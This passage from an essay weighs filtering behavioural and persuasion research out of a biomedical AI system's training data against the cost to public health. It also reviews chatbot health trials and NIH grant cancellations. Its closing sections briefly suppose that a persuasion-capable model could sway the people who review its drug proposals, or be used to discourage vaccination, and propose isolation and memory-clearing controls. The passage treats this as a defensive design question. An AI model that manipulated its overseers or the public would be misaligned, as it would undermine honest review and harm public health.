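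Filtering by covertness comes closer to addressing what people dislike about manipulation. It would remove methods that work only if the target doesn't notice them. But a method used openly can still do harm. When Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the ads and tailored them to different personalities, the ads' appeal did not change significantly. In the stock experiment, participants noticed the personalization and felt more influenced by it, but still moved toward the AI's ranking. They didn't rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy than other participants did, so a company that monitored only its users' ratings would have missed the effect.

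Covertness is also hard for a classifier to judge, because most trials don't test what happens when people are told about the influence. And a filter for hidden influence would remove studies that warn about it. *Sensed but Not Told*, for instance, deals with language models that adapt to people's bodily signals without telling them, which an overseer would want to know about.

The most workable option seems to be filtering by level of detail, with the developer keeping results and removing instructions. The system would learn that tailored letters brought in 4 more women per hundred, but not which paragraph addressed which worry. It would learn that motivational interviewing reduced drinking, but wouldn't be trained on the transcripts. Subgroup results would stay, so public health would lose less. Classification would also be easier, because a script or a table of decision rules looks different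 from a table of results, and the classifier wouldn't have to predict who might use a finding. The crudest version would keep only the abstracts of behavioral papers.

This rule would remove less than it appears to, because many journal articles, including those on dynamically tailored programs, already leave out the instructions. A capable model can also fill in what is missing. For example, it could probably write a letter after reading only that the letter "answered the worry they had named in a survey".

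## What would public health lose?

Without health behavior research, a biomedical system would be worst at tasks that depend on predicting what people will do, such as planning a vaccination campaign. It would probably design molecules as well as before.

The table assumes a broad filter that removes all five literatures. The estimates in the last column are rough because no one seems to have tested a filtered system on these tasks.

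| Task | What the system would lack | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a vaccination campaign | Trials of reminders, default appointments and free rides | Large |
| Estimating uptake in an epidemic model | Realistic figures for how many people respond | Large |
| Synthesizing behavioral trials for a guideline | The trials, and familiarity with their usual flaws | Large, or moderate if someone supplies the trials |
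| Drafting and comparing outbreak messages | Tests of wording and format | Moderate |
| Interpreting a drug trial in which patients skipped doses | Typical adherence rates and the weaknesses of each way to measure them | Moderate |
| Spotting a misleading risk claim | Evidence on which formats mislead people | Small |
| Designing molecules, predicting protein structures, reading scans | Almost nothing | Little or none |

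### Planning a campaign

A health department with money for one vaccination campaign might ask an AI system to choose between text reminders and free rides to the clinic. Without the trials, the system could conclude that rides would help because some people have no car. Most of the experts who forecast the CVS results also wrongly expected rides to help.

The department may also want to know whether the campaign will stop an outbreak. Suppose a new infection is about to reach a city of 100,000 where nobody is immune, and each infected person would pass it to four others. A vaccine fully protects 90% of the people who get it, and 75% of residents would get it without any campaign. That makes 67.5% of the city immune, so each case infects 4 × (1 − 0.675), or 1.3 others, and the outbreak grows. For the outbreak to shrink, each case must infect fewer than one other person, which requires just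 over 83% of residents to get the vaccine.

The system now has to assume how much text reminders would add. The table shows what a simple epidemic model predicts if ten infected travelers arrive and everyone mixes evenly.

| Effect of reminders | Uptake | People infected by each case at first | Total infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminders | 75% | 1.30 | About 14,000 |
| Reminders add 2 percentage points | 77% | 1.23 | About 11,000 |
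| Reminders add 10 percentage points | 85% | 0.94 | About 170 |

If the system assumes 10 points and the true figure is 2, the department expects a small cluster of cases but gets about 11,000 infections. The system could make this mistake even if all its virology were correct.

Ten points is a plausible guess, because the average nudge reported in academic journals had nearly that large an effect. A system trained on the whole literature could also pick the wrong figure, but it would at least have learned from the large vaccine trials, where texts added about 2 points.

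A careful system would run the model with several values for the effect of reminders. But values from 0 to 10 points give results from about 170 to 14,000 infections, so the department would learn only that it needs a better estimate of the effect. If the department knew that reminders add about 2 points, it would see that they can't close a gap of more than 8 points, and it could consider clinics in schools or a vaccine requirement instead.

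### When patients skip doses

A system that only develops drugs would also need some of this research. Suppose a new drug lowers blood pressure by 10 mmHg in people who take it, but 40% of the patients assigned to it never do. Researchers normally compare everyone assigned to the drug with everyone assigned to the placebo, because random assignment makes the groups alike. The average difference between the groups is 6 mmHg, so a system that doesn't account for patients not taking the drug would underestimate its effect in those who do.

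Dividing 6 by 0.6 gives the correct 10 mmHg, as long as being assigned to the drug affects blood pressure only by getting people to take it. This method comes from statistics, so the system would probably still know it. But it would know less about whether to believe the 60%, since patients who want to look good may overreport taking the drug. It might also compare patients who took the drug with patients who didn't, which is misleading because people who faithfully take even a placebo tend to live longer than those who don't.

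Skipped doses also increase the number of patients a trial needs, which is inversely proportional to the square of the expected effect. If skipped doses reduce a drug's effect from 10 mmHg to 6 mmHg, the trial needs about 2.8 times as many patients (1 ÷ 0.6²). A system that assumes perfect adherence would design trials that are too small, and a company could abandon good drugs as a result. A filter that kept adherence figures would prevent most of this.

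Molecular design is different, because whether a molecule binds to a protein doesn't depend on anyone's habits. A small exception is that a chemist may prefer a slightly weaker molecule that lasts long enough for patients to take once a day, and the evidence that simpler dosing helps comes from adherence research.

### Messages, guidelines and risk claims

If measles broke out at a school, a filtered system could still write an accurate notice about symptoms, timing and the vaccine, but it would be worse at choosing between two accurate drafts. It might not anticipate that a badly worded statement of uncertainty could make parents worry more about the vaccine. The loss is moderate because competent messages often do about equally well, so the trials are more useful for ruling out bad messages than for finding the best one.

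For a guideline on whether clinics should offer motivational interviewing, the system couldn't draw on trials it had never seen. If the guideline panel supplied them, it could pool the results with the same methods it uses for drug trials. But it might give too little weight to whether the comparison group got a leaflet or another treatment. It might also treat one session and 70 sessions as the same program. A capable system could notice some of these differences by reading the papers.

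Spotting a misleading risk claim is mostly arithmetic, so a one-line instruction to look for absolute risks would restore much of what the filter removed.

### What AI has done with this knowledge

Trials of general chatbots, whose developers had not filtered out this research, give some idea of what public health could gain from AI trained on it. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who said they had never been screened for colorectal cancer or weren't sure. One group read a short story unrelated to screening, and another read a patient summary from a medical journal. A third read a single message that GPT-4.1 had tailored to facts such as their age and gender. The fourth chatted with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to use motivational interviewing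 (MI).

Participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they intended to have a stool test or a colonoscopy within a year. Compared with the short story, the journal's summary raised intentions to have a stool test by 7.5 points, the single AI message by 12.9 and the chatbot by 13.8. All three also raised intentions to have a colonoscopy, but neither AI version beat the summary. The chatbot took participants three minutes longer than the single message and had no detectable extra benefit, although the trial was too imprecise to show that the two were equally good.

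The comparison with the summary somewhat favors the AI. The summary was written to explain a screening recommendation to patients in general, while the AI messages were tailored and often appealed to family responsibility. The trial was also a weak test of MI, because the chatbot taught in 65% of its turns and rarely explored people's feelings. Two clinicians reviewed a sample of 100 AI messages between them and found every message accurate and appropriate.

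Sehgal and colleagues did not measure whether anyone got screened. They cite a two-week school program in which parents used a chatbot about the HPV vaccine, which prevents several cancers. Three times as many children got the vaccine or had an appointment for it as in a group without the program. That measure is closer to behavior, but it includes children who only had an appointment. In another study they cite, a three-minute chat about the same vaccine did no better than a factsheet that took as long to read.

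In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025), 106 smokers talked with a chatbot based on GPT-4o for about 19 minutes. A week later, their confidence that they could quit had risen from 2.8 to 4.5 out of 10. They also rated quitting as slightly more important, but their readiness to quit did not change significantly. An automated check classified 98% of the chatbot's remarks as consistent with motivational interviewing, compared with 92% in a set of good sessions with human counsellors. The smokers rated the chatbot's empathy 42 out of 50, while patients in an earlier study rated nurses' empathy 46.

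Without a control group, the study can't show how much of the gain in confidence came from the chatbot. The researchers picked mostly smokers with low confidence, and people chosen for a low score tend to score higher the next time even without help. Paid participants may also have wanted to please. Confidence predicts quitting, but a gain in confidence doesn't show that anyone smoked less.

The two trials show that current models can produce useful health advice. Neither trial compared a model trained on behavioral research with one trained without it, so they don't show that the models learned to do this from medical journals.

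### Can AI predict what a trial will find?

A health department could save money if an AI system could predict which message would work best before anyone ran a trial. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments, which had measured 476 effects among 105,165 people. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished experiments, whose results could not have been in the training data.

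Those experiments measured answers to survey questions. Hewitt's team also tested predictions for nine megastudies, some of which measured behavior in the field, and those predictions were much less accurate. One reason may be that the messages in a megastudy often have nearly equal effects. Behavior also depends on things a survey leaves out, such as whether the clinic is open after work.

In 2025, Yaoyu Chen, Yuheng Hu and Yingda Lu reported that their language model system predicted the findings of 319 field experiments from the economics literature with 78% accuracy. But these experiments were already published, so the model may have learned some of the results in training.

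GPT-4's success at predicting the results of unpublished experiments suggests that it was not just remembering particular papers. It may have learned general patterns from behavioral research, from ordinary writing about people, or from both. A system trained only on filtered biomedical journals would have seen little of either, so it would probably predict badly. Someone who wants to prevent manipulation might welcome that, since a model that can predict which message will raise vaccination rates can also help choose one that will lower them.

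### The grants that NIH ended

A funding dispute in the United States offers a comparison from outside AI. *Designing for Adolescent Voice in Health Decisions* (Steenstra, Patkar et al., 2026) describes a trial of a phone app in which an animated doctor discusses the HPV vaccine with parents and children. The researchers planned to recruit 875 parent-child pairs and count how many of the children got the vaccine within 16 months, which would have been a test of behavior.

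The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, ended the grant five months into the trial. The researchers had recruited 50 pairs, and 21 of them had completed the surveys before and after their clinic visit. Intentions to vaccinate rose most when the child used the app too, but each group had only four to nine pairs, so this could easily be chance.

The letter ending the grant said that NIH would not prioritize research on why people hesitate to get vaccinated or on how to increase their interest. NPR's *NIH cuts funding for vaccine-hesitancy research. mRNA research may be next* (2025) reported that NIH leaders had circulated the same wording internally in March 2025 and that the agency had cancelled more than 40 grants related to vaccine hesitancy. These were part of a much larger set of cancellations that included research on gender identity and racial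 disparities.

Researchers, health organizations and 16 states sued over the cancellations. In June 2025, Judge William Young ruled that both the directives behind the cancellations and the resulting cancellations of the plaintiffs' grants were unlawful. In August, the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to let NIH stop paying about $783 million in grants while the case continued, and 5–4 to leave in place the part of Young's ruling that struck down the directives, according to NPR's *Supreme Court allows NIH to stop making nearly $800M in research grants* (2025). CSPI's *NIH Grants Termination*, an account by one of the groups behind the lawsuit, explains that the Court thought claims over cancelled grants probably belonged in the court that handles government contracts.

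In December 2025, the two sides settled the part of the case about stalled grant applications, and NIH agreed to decide on them without using the directives. The agreement, attached to *Defendants Notice of Supplemental Authority* (Wei, 2026), does not require NIH to fund any particular application or cover grants already cancelled. It listed more than 5,000 applications, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Public Health Association v. National Institutes of Health*, and NIH reportedly approved 499 of them on the day of the agreement.

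LeMoult (2026) reported in *Federal appeals court hears challenge to Trump administration's NIH funding cuts* that NIH had also restored many of the cancelled grants by January 2026, when an appeals court heard arguments about Young's ruling. The case was still listed as ongoing in July. It is unclear how many of the vaccine hesitancy grants NIH restored. When Steenstra's team published its results in 2026, it still hoped to complete the trial one day.

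A new group of researchers sued NIH in September 2026, alleging that it had resumed cancelling grants over their viewpoints. In Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), they say that NIH screens grants for 235 terms and makes researchers remove any it finds. The terms include "vaccine refusal", according to Higher Ed Dive's *Researchers sue NIH alleging unconstitutional grant screening process*. One plaintiff is Dolores Albarracín, who led the broad comparison of behavioral interventions discussed earlier. No court has yet ruled on the allegations, and NIH has declined to comment on them.

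In a separate case in July 2026, Judge Indira Talwani ruled that the government can't cancel existing grants just because its priorities have changed. The plaintiffs had asked only for protection against future cancellations (Higher Ed Dive, *Trump officials can’t revoke grants due to new agency goals, judge rules*). On December 3, an appeals court refused to suspend the judgment while the government appeals (Ferrarin, 2026, *1st Circ. Won't Halt Mass. Ruling Foiling Grant Terminations*). The ruling gives existing grants some protection for now, but it doesn't restore the ones NIH had already ended or require NIH to fund new research on vaccine hesitancy.

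### Ending research and hiding it

The NIH cancellations stopped some new studies but left the existing literature available, so a nurse planning a flu campaign in 2026 can still read the Walmart and CVS trials. A training filter would not stop scientists from running new studies, but the AI system would have neither those nor the old ones.

Steenstra's team knows which question it could not answer, but a filtered system that has never encountered the vaccine trials may give a confident estimate of uptake without any sign that better evidence exists.

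In other ways, the NIH cuts did more harm. They affected everyone who would have used the results, while a filter affects only the people who rely on one system. A developer can also restore the missing papers to a system, but researchers can no longer recruit the families who would have joined the HPV trial in 2025. The two losses would become more alike if most health departments depended on the same filtered system and stopped employing people who know the literature.

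### Substitutes for the missing knowledge

Human specialists could restore much of what a planner needs, sometimes with a single number. In the epidemic example, a specialist could tell the system that reminders add about 2 percentage points, and the system could do the rest of the planning while learning almost nothing about how to persuade anyone.

For this to work, someone has to notice that a number is missing. A developer could instruct the system to leave every assumption about human behavior blank and ask for it. The specialist would also need to look the answer up, because experts' unaided forecasts can be far off, as they were for CVS. Small health departments, which are among those with the most to gain from AI, may not have a specialist at all. There is also a risk that the system will gradually learn about people from the specialists' corrections, if the developer uses them for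 further training.

Staff could also restore particular findings quickly by supplying documents at run time, since filtered models can use a supplied abstract nearly as well as unfiltered ones. Using the documents well is harder. For example, a system given only the 2010 study of default appointments might overestimate how well such appointments work.

Skills are also harder to supply than findings. The first version of the chatbot for smokers had a short prompt instructing GPT-4o to rely on its existing knowledge of MI. Experienced clinicians then read practice conversations and had the prompt revised until the chatbot wrote shorter replies, took time to build rapport and waited for the right moment to start planning. Ali and colleagues started with a model that had already learned the method. A filtered model would need a much longer prompt and might still do worse.

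Supplying documents brings back the original risk, because the system has persuasion knowledge while it can read them. A developer could limit this by supplying tables of results instead of counseling transcripts and by clearing the system's memory after each task. The copy that reads the documents should also have no contact with the people who review its drug proposals. Staff must follow these precautions every time, whereas a training filter needs no daily attention.

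A separate public health system trained on the full literature would restore the most of what the field would lose, while the system that proposes drugs would stay filtered. This would fit Skladany's exception for limited systems in public health. Staff would keep the two apart by passing only specific figures between them, using different reviewers for each, and excluding the public health system's output from the other's training data.

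This arrangement protects the reviewers of drug proposals, but it puts the more persuasive system in contact with the public. Someone could steal or misuse it to discourage vaccination. The added danger is probably small, though, because general chatbots can already write persuasive health messages. Sehgal and colleagues used a commercial model, and a health department could do the same instead of building its own.

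Some work is hard to divide between two systems. To interpret a drug trial in which patients skipped many doses, a person would have to combine one system's answers about the drug with the other's answers about the patients.

For routine planning, the best substitute is probably a specialist who uses a general model to search the literature and gives the biomedical system only the figures it needs. That may be too slow in a fast outbreak, when a department has to revise its uptake estimates and public messages every day. A separate AI system for public health would then be more useful, if people check its messages before they go out.
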